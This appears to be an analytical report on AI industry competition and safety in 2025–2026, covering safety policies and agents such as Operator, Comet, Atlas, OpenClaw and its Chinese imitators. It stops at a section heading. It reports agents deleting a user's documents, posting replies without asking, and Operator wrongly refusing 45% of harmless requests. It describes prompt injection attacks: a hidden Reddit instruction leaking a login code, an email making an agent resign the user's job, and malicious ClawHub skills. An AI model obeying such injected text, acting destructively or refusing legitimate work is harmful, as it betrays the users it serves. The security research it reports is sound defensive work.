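| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 23 days later | It had tested the system before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

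A late document prevents outsiders from raising objections before people start using the model, though it does not prove that the company tested late. Google's explanation resembles its defence of Bard in 2023, when it also called a widely available product an experiment.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety document. Competitors thus put some pressure on a firm that fell below the usual standard, although OpenAI had itself published safety documentation late.

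### DeepSeek at the top of the app charts

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights or use the model for free in DeepSeek's app. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases".

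On 31 January, 11 days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users. The date is weak evidence that OpenAI rushed, because Altman had said in December that he planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January. OpenAI is more likely to have brought forward deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, which it released two days after o3-mini without a system card. Altman did not say which releases he planned to bring forward. In China, Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday.

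Regulators focused on privacy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned DeepSeek on 28 January. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February on the privacy regulator's advice and resumed them in late April after making changes. Neither action could affect copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

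R1's safeguards performed poorly in tests. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked it with 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview let through 26%, but GPT-4o let through 86% and Meta's Llama 3.1 96%, so R1 was not the only model with weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a newer version of R1 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The US government sees DeepSeek as a strategic rival, but the centre's results are consistent with Cisco's.

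The 8% figure suggests that leading American firms had not weakened their models' refusals to DeepSeek's level. DeepSeek may have had a greater effect on testing, since TechBriefly attributes OpenAI's shorter tests partly to competition from freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek's.

### OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red", the term Google's leaders had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. According to press reports of his memo, staff were to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and OpenAI would postpone other projects, including advertising and shopping and health agents. Some of these projects would have raised safety questions too, so the pressure to improve ChatGPT delayed other risky products.

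OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. OpenAI published a safety document on the day of release.

The report about overruled employees is evidence of haste, but they reportedly wanted to make the model better, which doesn't necessarily mean safer. Google's 2022 slides described faster ethics reviews and a new level of acceptable risk, but no comparable passage from Altman's memo is public. The most worrying reported detail is an instruction to make better use of "user signals", because such signals had contributed to the April update that flattered users.

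### What the competitor clauses allow

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 contains the best-known competitor clause. OpenAI says in its summary that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. An example is a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

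Under the framework, OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk could be hard to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model blocks 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 99%. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they blocked only 60%, the attacker would succeed 70% of the time. But if every request that got past OpenAI's safeguards would also get past the rival's, the attacker would succeed 50% of the time in both cases. Whether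 a careless rival makes a safeguard pointless therefore depends on how much the two models' failures overlap, which is hard to measure.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the repeated undercutting that occurs in Armstrong and colleagues' model. One careless developer could still lead all the others to lower their protections to just above its own. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI.

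*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, like OpenAI, indicate in varying wording that they weigh their models' risks against those of competitors' models.

| Policy | How a competitor's model matters | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic's added risk is small; it admits the overall risk and urges the US government to regulate |
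| OpenAI, from April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirmation, no meaningful added risk, public notice and stronger safeguards than the rival's |
| Meta, 2025 | The strictest threshold asks whether Meta's model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | The comparison is part of the threshold |
| Google, April 2026 | Similar public models with few safeguards count towards finding the remaining misuse risk acceptable | No duty to announce that the comparison affected the decision |

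Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the comparison with other companies' models part of an ordinary release decision, so outsiders might never learn that it affected the outcome. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and only the formal clause requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment.

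No company is publicly known to have used one of these clauses to weaken a safeguard. When OpenAI wrote its clause, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology, so a rival of similar ability, such as DeepSeek, could not have triggered the clause.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It promised to pause training or delay release if a model needed safeguards that the company did not yet have in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removes that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

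The policy describes a collective action problem: if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quoted a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

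Inconclusive tests were another reason, besides competition. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Some of the stricter safeguards might also be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

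Another problem with the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a danger threshold had been crossed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the critics' case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and he quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that breaking the promise makes future cooperation harder and gives other firms an excuse to avoid costly precautions. He also thinks the change goes well beyond the old competitor clause, which applied when a rival had already crossed a threshold or was about to, because Anthropic is now allowed to cross one first.

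The critics still see merit in admitting the change openly. Habryka called the old policy unworkable but thought Anthropic should still answer for breaking it. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, then came to a similar view of the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest change to a promise the company would not keep. But they fear that other firms will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures.

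As part of its disclosures, Anthropic reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. The company still writes the reports and, in most cases, decides what to leave out.

The new policy also contains clauses that require Anthropic to be more cautious, depending on its competitors' positions. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions. But "highly capable" means able to automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams, so these promises may not apply for some time. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

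Anthropic gave up a promise about more dangerous future models but kept every safeguard then in use. It did so before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise. The policy acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

### More policies and the first laws

More firms adopted written policies even as individual promises became weaker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* first compared three policies and later listed twelve. Anthropic credits its own example for some of this growth. Governments also contributed. Meta wrote its policy to meet commitments that it and other companies had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

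Written safety policies did not spread to every developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

California turned part of the voluntary practice into law. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, a requirement that addresses the reporting delays of 2024 and 2025. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The firm in the earlier illustrative example, which loses $5 million for each week it waits, would lose more than that in two days.

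The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it set measurable limits on acceptable risk and explain how they use those limits to make decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

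These rules make it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly, but leave it much freedom over what the framework contains. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published separate frameworks for their legal duties, which lets them change their voluntary promises without changing the documents regulators rely on.

Google did not follow Anthropic's retreat. In its April 2026 framework update, published two months after Anthropic's, Google began tracking some risks at a lower level of danger and raised its standard for protecting models against theft. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release.

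### What the safety scores show

The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade leading developers on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and 1.0 is a D. The December 2025 figures come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
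| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | 0.98 |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the average score for the six companies included in all three editions rose from 1.25 to 1.74, still below a C. The institute changed its questions between editions, so part of the rise may be due to those changes. The same three companies stayed on top, while Meta climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had released its Muse Spark model that April and said in a technical post that it had evaluated the model extensively under an updated safety framework (Fortune, 2026).

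OpenAI led the 2026 index in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. This is consistent with the complaints from 2025, since a company can run more kinds of test and still give each tester less time.

A second index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives less encouraging results. Run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, it scores how much companies disclose about their models' data, computing power, risks and effects. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The 2025 edition used revised questions and a different group of companies, which may explain some of the fall. The two indices also measure different things, so a developer can write a better policy on biological weapons while disclosing less about its training data.

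### Consumer demand and rivalry over capability

Consumer demand best explains the timing of some launches. On the day DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT, Altman promised earlier releases. His "code red" was about the everyday quality of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used.

Competition for users explains the written policies less well. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Few people choose a chatbot by how well its maker guards against such harm, so a firm would gain few users by weakening its policy. Falling behind in capability is a greater danger to the firm, and Anthropic said it feared this. A pause in training would have held back its next models even if its current products remained popular.

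The order of events supports this reading. Anthropic changed its policy 12 weeks after OpenAI's code red, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. The two kinds of pressure still overlap, because a popular product brings in money for computing power and a more capable model attracts users.

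## AI browsers, OpenClaw and its Chinese imitators, 2025 to mid-2026

By 2025, companies were letting their models take actions as well as write text, first in web browsers and then through people's own accounts and devices. A person can ignore the bad text a chatbot writes when it follows a bad instruction, but an agent may carry out the instruction before anyone notices.

Agents are most dangerous when they read text from strangers, have access to private data, and can send messages or change files. A stranger can then use prompt injection, sending an email with instructions for the agent to find a password and forward it. The attack fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities, but an agent that handles someone's email needs all of them.

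### Operator's precautions in January 2025

OpenAI's Operator used a web browser much as a person does, by looking at the screen and moving a cursor. The Decoder reported in January 2025 that concerns about prompt injection had apparently delayed its release. Anthropic had already released an agent that could use a computer, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticised Anthropic for releasing it without proper safeguards. If the report is right, OpenAI let a competitor release an agent first while OpenAI worked on safety.

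OpenAI released its agent Operator to a limited group of users on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the agent made 13 errors when given 100 typical tasks without safeguards. Five of these were severe or hard to reverse, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before buying something, sending a message or deleting data, and estimated that this removed about 90% of the risk from such mistakes.

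Operator asked the user before acting in 92% of the test cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that took 20 consequential actions a day would, on average, take one or two of them without asking. OpenAI therefore added a "watch mode", which paused Operator on sensitive sites such as email if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse bank transactions and other high-stakes tasks.

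OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The attacks worked 62% of the time with no protection and 23% of the time after OpenAI's changes to the model. A separate monitor, which scanned the screen and paused the agent if it detected a possible attack, caught 76 of 77 attempts. These precautions made Operator less useful. In a standard test that included harmless requests, it wrongly refused 45% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

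Operator did not become a hit. In July 2025, OpenAI built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent, whose launch the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* calls underwhelming.

### Manus, Comet and Atlas

Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up, appeared on 6 March 2025, 42 days after Operator. It attracted great interest, but the company admitted users by invitation, partly because it was short of servers. Manus worked on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so a mistaken command could damage files the user had uploaded there but could not reach their laptop.

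AI browsers removed some of this separation. Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October. Both put an agent in the browser where users were already logged in to their email, bank and social media accounts.

On 25 July, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a serious flaw in Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib explain that Comet passed a web page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page that contained a hidden instruction. The agent opened the user's email, found a login code and published it in a reply, which would have let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

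Perplexity issued a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. On 13 August Brave thought the problem was solved, but after publishing its findings on 20 August it discovered that similar attacks still worked. PPC Land quotes Perplexity as saying it had fixed the flaw, and reports that two months later Brave found another way to attack, through screenshots. Brave was developing its own browsing agent and so had a commercial interest in Comet's faults, but Perplexity acknowledged the original flaw.

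In Brave's demonstration, Comet posted the reply without asking the user. OpenAI had published its rule about confirming such actions six months earlier, so Perplexity launched with weaker protection than a competitor had already shown was possible. There is no public evidence that competition was the reason for the weaker protection.

OpenAI kept much of Operator's protection in Atlas. The agent was designed to ask before consequential actions, and users could run it logged out, without access to their accounts. But within two days of the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that users were sharing successful prompt injections.

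In December OpenAI updated Atlas after its own testing found a new class of attacks. It had trained a model to write prompt injections, try them on a simulated agent and use the agent's reasoning to improve them. In one example, a planted email made the agent resign from the user's job when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the browser's agent to resist these attacks, but its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

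### OpenClaw takes over the user's computer

OpenClaw was the first agent to change many competitors' plans. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it alone as a weekend project and published its first code on 25 November 2025. He called it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He briefly renamed it Moltbot, then changed the name to OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

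OpenClaw drew two million visitors in a single week, according to the announcement of its new name. On GitHub, where programmers share code and can mark projects with a star, it had more than 114,000 stars on 30 January (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). On 15 February, Willison (2026) wrote that it had 196,000 stars and that 600 people had contributed code.

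OpenClaw is a harness, software that connects a model to tools and stores a memory of earlier work. It has no model of its own, so the user chooses one. A user might ask it on WhatsApp to sort some invoices. The Gateway, a program on the user's computer, receives the message and passes it to the agent along with earlier conversation. The model plans the steps and can read files, control a browser or run commands. OpenClaw then sends back the result and saves a record.

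This design gave the agent much the same access as its owner's account, which could include tax returns and saved passwords. Operator's users depended on limits that OpenAI set, but OpenClaw's users had to set many of their own. China's industry ministry found that even OpenClaw's default configuration could be risky. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes agents that attackers had tricked into uploading financial information and cryptocurrency wallet keys, and others that had deleted emails and code.

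Security experts warned about OpenClaw early. In January Willison called it his current pick for the software "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", referring to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. The networking company Cisco called it "an absolute nightmare" for security, and the security firm CrowdStrike advised organisations to treat any copy on a work device as a potential security incident, according to EyeShenzhen's *'AI Lobster' craze sparks innovation — and alarm* (2026).

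As with Stable Diffusion in 2022, anyone could download OpenClaw, and nobody could recall the copies. Steinberger said security had become his top priority, and he could improve the next version, but each user had to install the update.

### Moltbook's open database

On 28 January 2026 Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur with no role in OpenClaw, launched Moltbook, a social network on which agents were supposed to talk to each other while humans watched. Schlicht had an AI write the site's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that the security firm Wiz found a database key in code the site sent to every visitor's browser. Because the database lacked the usual access rules, anyone with the key could read and change everything in it.

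Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders could access thousands of private messages on Moltbook, over 35,000 email addresses and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Wiz also found that Moltbook had no way to distinguish agents from people using scripts, and that a relatively small number of people were running many bots each. The number of agents is therefore a poor estimate of how many people used OpenClaw.

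Write access to the database was arguably worse than the leak, because an intruder could have placed instructions in posts that other people's agents would read, and those agents might have had access to their owners' email and files. Moltbook fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it, but its normal design was also risky. Moltbook instructed agents to return regularly and download new instructions, so whoever controlled the site could in principle have redirected all of them at once.

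### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw's users could add abilities by installing skills, mostly from a public registry called ClawHub. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes programs. When a task seems to match a skill's description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them. OpenAI's GPTs were also mostly instructions, but they ran inside ChatGPT, whereas a malicious skill could use whatever powers the user had given OpenClaw.

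At first, ClawHub required only an instruction file and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts to make them appear first.

Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and announced on 1 February that 341 were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of these included instructions to install a fake prerequisite, which was really a program that steals data from Apple computers.

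The security company Snyk published a more detailed audit four days later. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) collected a historical copy of ClawHub's skills and the 100 most used skills from another registry, skills.sh. Their scanner combined fixed rules with language models that judged each skill against a list of threats. The most serious threats on the list were hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. The researchers then checked some of the flagged skills by hand.

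The scanner flagged 534 of 3,984 skills (13.4%) as having at least one critical problem, and the researchers confirmed 76 skills as malicious. Eight of the 76 were still available when the researchers published. The 76 are a minimum, because the team did not have time to check every flagged skill. The scanner found no critical problems in the 100 popular skills from skills.sh, which suggests that it did not simply flag everything. Its detection of the 76 malicious skills is weaker evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers had found them by checking what it flagged.

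Other counts differ widely.

| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | 76 confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Later February count | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | 7.7% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 in public registries | 157 confirmed by behaviour | 0.2% |

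*ASTELD* (2026) gives the February count of 824 and attributes it to the security firm Bitdefender. The last row comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which covered two community registries and used a stricter test. The Chinese security company Antiy attributed 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. A few attackers could greatly inflate the totals by uploading near-copies. None of the figures measures how many people installed the skills.

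Some reports have also confused flawed skills with malicious ones. *SoK* (2026) gives ClawHub a "36.8% malicious-skill rate". That figure matches the share of skills in which Snyk's scanner found less serious issues, such as reading public web pages, and many of those skills were harmless.

After the first reports, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to scan the skills published on ClawHub and rescan them daily. The project warned that this was "not a silver bullet". Malware scanners look mainly for harmful code, but a skill can also do damage through plain-English instructions, such as an instruction to send a file to a stranger. ClawHub thus raised its baseline safety measures soon after a scandal, as Character.AI did after its first lawsuit.

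### The followers in China

OpenClaw was especially popular in China, where people called using it "raising a lobster", after its logo. SecurityScorecard, a firm that monitors computer security, counted 85,000 active copies there in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States. In early March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops.

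Dozens of companies released similar products within weeks. They could build on Steinberger's code, which was free to use, and they could earn more from agents than from chatbots. Model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Cloud companies could also rent out the computers that ran the agents.

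The main launches in China are listed below, along with two American hires.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Product or hire | Where the agent ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | OpenAI | Hired Steinberger | OpenClaw moved to an independent foundation |
| 6 March | Xiaomi | miclaw, in limited testing | Xiaomi phones |
| 9 March | Tencent | WorkBuddy | The user's computer |
| 10 March | Honor | Lobster Universe | Honor phones, tablets and computers |
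| 11 March | Huawei | Xiaoyi Claw | Huawei devices |
| By mid-March | ByteDance | ArkClaw | Cloud machine |
| By mid-March | MiniMax | MaxClaw | Cloud machine |
| By mid-March | Moonshot AI | Kimi Claw | Cloud machine, or the user's own copy of OpenClaw |
| By mid-March | Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | AutoClaw | The user's computer |
| By mid-March | Meta | Hired Moltbook's team | Not applicable |
| March | Tencent | QClaw | The user's computer, with a protective sandbox |
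| March | Alibaba | JVS Claw | Cloud machine |
| March | Baidu | DuClaw | Cloud machine |

Xiaomi began its tests 101 days after Steinberger published the first code for OpenClaw, but 35 days after Willison called it the hottest project in AI. The shorter interval better measures how quickly companies responded, because few people had heard of OpenClaw before January.

### Local computers and cloud machines

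ByteDance, MiniMax, Alibaba and Baidu moved the agent from the user's computer to the cloud. A cloud machine starts with none of the user's files or saved passwords, so a mistaken command can destroy only what the user has put there. But people still connect their email and calendars to it, and an attacker who takes control of the agent can use those connections. According to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026), engineers at ByteDance's cloud business warned that moving OpenClaw to the cloud did not by itself remove the risk.

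Tencent's QClaw and Z.ai's AutoClaw kept OpenClaw's local design but were easier to install. Both could open files and run commands on the user's computer. Tencent added a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach outside its own area. Easier installation added risk, because OpenClaw's difficult setup had kept away many people who knew little about configuring permissions.

A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that QClaw permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for clients, after he asked it to sort his files into two folders. A sandbox would not necessarily have prevented this, because QClaw needed access to the files to sort them. A confirmation step before deletion, like the one OpenAI gave Operator, might have saved the documents.

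*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six of these agents would carry out instructions that might form part of a cyberattack. It used 205 test cases in 13 categories, from scanning a network to stealing credentials.

| Agent | Where it ran | Attacks that succeeded | Data theft attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | Cloud | 16% | 0% |
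| OpenClaw | User's computer | 19% | 0% |
| ArkClaw | Cloud | 30% | 13% |
| Kimi Claw | Cloud | 41% | 0% |
| AutoClaw | User's computer | 50% | 13% |
| QClaw | User's computer | 55% | 80% |

All the followers except MaxClaw did worse than OpenClaw overall, although the comparison is not entirely fair. The agents used different models, and the OpenClaw figures come from a version running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which refused many dangerous requests. Some of the "attacks" were commands an administrator might use every day, such as listing network connections.

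In one comparison, OpenClaw and Kimi Claw both used the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw carried out 8% of the instructions to spread to other machines on a network, and Kimi Claw carried out 67%. The researchers think Kimi Claw's software probably explains the difference, because it gave the model more tools and more readily continued through many steps. Moonshot had added a filter that blocked messages with certain sensitive terms, but it evidently did not stop most of the attempts.

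The tests measured how readily an agent obeyed, not how much damage it could do by obeying. A cloud agent can be easy to misuse without affecting the user's laptop. QClaw's results are more worrying because it obeyed most often and had access to the user's own machine.

### National warnings and local subsidies

Chinese authorities warned people about OpenClaw and paid them to use it at the same time.

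| Date in 2026 | Warnings and limits | Official support |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | The industry ministry warns about default and improper settings | |
| 7–8 March | | Futian, a district of Shenzhen, presents an office system equipped with OpenClaw |
| 9 March | | Longgang, another Shenzhen district, and a high-tech district in Wuxi announce subsidies |
| 11 March | Bloomberg reports limits on use in state bodies | |
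| By mid-March | CNCERT lists four hazards | |
| Mid-March | The Ministry of State Security warns of fraud and disinformation | |
| Late March | Cyberspace authorities publish guidelines | |
| Early May | National policy calls for safe use of agents | The same policy describes 19 areas in which to use them |

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said some installations posed "extremely high" risks. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, was concerned about malicious add-ons and agents that misunderstood their users. The Ministry of State Security said criminals could hijack agents to commit fraud or spread disinformation, and that malicious add-ons were harder to detect than ordinary malware.

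Longgang offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to companies run by a single founder. It also encouraged platforms to install OpenClaw for free and proposed up to 2 million yuan for firms that contributed important code or skills. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industry. The national government wanted more than 70% of enterprises in fields such as manufacturing to use agents by 2027, so local officials had reason to promote OpenClaw.

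Sources disagree about how strict the limits on state bodies were. Gordon, citing Bloomberg, says government agencies and state-owned enterprises were warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices. The Wire China says regulators banned employees of these bodies from deploying it. Futian's system was a different case, and perhaps a partial exception. A contractor had built it with only nine core tools, and each department had to appoint someone to supervise it.

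Zhang Yi, founder of the consultancy iiMedia, told AFP in a report carried by The Standard that the mixed signals reflected "cautious tolerance". The authorities also had different jobs. A district that wants start-ups gains little by discouraging a popular tool, while a security agency takes the blame if hackers exploit it.

### Whether safeguards came before the warnings

The most important safeguard, running OpenClaw on a separate machine, came first. Caixin Global reports that in January, before the industry ministry's first warning, Tencent was already working on a template for running OpenClaw in its cloud. Tencent sells cloud computing and could earn more money from this safer design, so safety was probably not its main reason.

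A month after the February warning, Tencent and Z.ai launched QClaw and AutoClaw, which both still ran on the user's computer. By then the companies also knew about the malicious skills, but QClaw remained compatible with ClawHub.

The warnings probably had more effect on customers. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the warnings led many users to switch to Chinese versions and hosted services, which seemed safer or easier to control. Baidu promoted DuClaw partly by saying that it kept the agent in an isolated environment. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that firms will compete on safety only if buyers can recognise it. Few users can judge how well a cloud machine is isolated or how easily a stranger could get its agent to follow instructions, though anyone can tell whether an agent runs on their own laptop. Companies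 therefore had more reason to advertise cloud hosting than to fix the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found.

### After the craze

Enthusiasm for agents in China had cooled by April. Beginners found them hard to manage, and heavy use of the best models could cost hundreds of yuan a day. Some people who had queued to install the software later paid engineers to remove it. Companies still kept developing agents, and on 20 May Alibaba released MuleRun, which it presented as a safe way to run code and automate tasks.

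In early May, three national agencies issued a policy that encouraged companies to adopt agents and gave general guidance on safety. The authorities were also drafting technical standards for agents, and one proposal would give each agent an identity traceable to its owner. None of these measures recalled OpenClaw or its imitators.

ClawHub kept adding checks. By 31 May it was comparing the results of three scanners, and a language model then gave each skill a verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills and found that this process had labelled 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, mostly because each scanner looked for different dangers.

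Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or for Nvidia, which makes one of the scanners. They do not present the verdicts as proof. The 206 are also not evidence that malicious skills had become rarer since February, because the sample included only skills still public. Independent work suggests that the checks missed many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously unknown ones in three registries that scanned their contents, including ClawHub. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), the European Union's computer emergency team described another malicious skill in June, which used DeepSeek's name to trick people and agents into running harmful installation steps.

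American companies responded to OpenClaw more slowly than Chinese ones. Anthropic began charging subscribers extra to use Claude with OpenClaw, citing engineering constraints, though the change also favoured Anthropic's own tools. OpenAI hired Steinberger and then announced that it was building a replacement. Large American companies did not offer comparable personal agents to a mass audience until September 2026, when Meta released Muse.

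## Meta's Muse and the rival personal agents, September to December 2026

On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent. Personal agents are AI systems that act through a user's accounts and devices. Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate with strangers while the user does something else. OpenClaw could already do similar things, but its users had to install it and set many of its limits themselves, whereas Muse came as an ordinary app with a free tier. At first Meta offered Muse only to adults in the United States, who could also message it in WhatsApp, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

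Meta's employees had used Muse since early 2026, about the time OpenClaw became popular. Meta has not said whether OpenClaw prompted the project. Meta released Muse to the public 221 days after Willison called OpenClaw the hottest project in AI, while Xiaomi began testing its own agent 35 days after his remark. Safety work may explain part of the difference. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, wrote that most of the effort on Muse had gone into making it operate more safely (Sheasha, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, 2026).

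### Ten million accounts and Meta's own advertising

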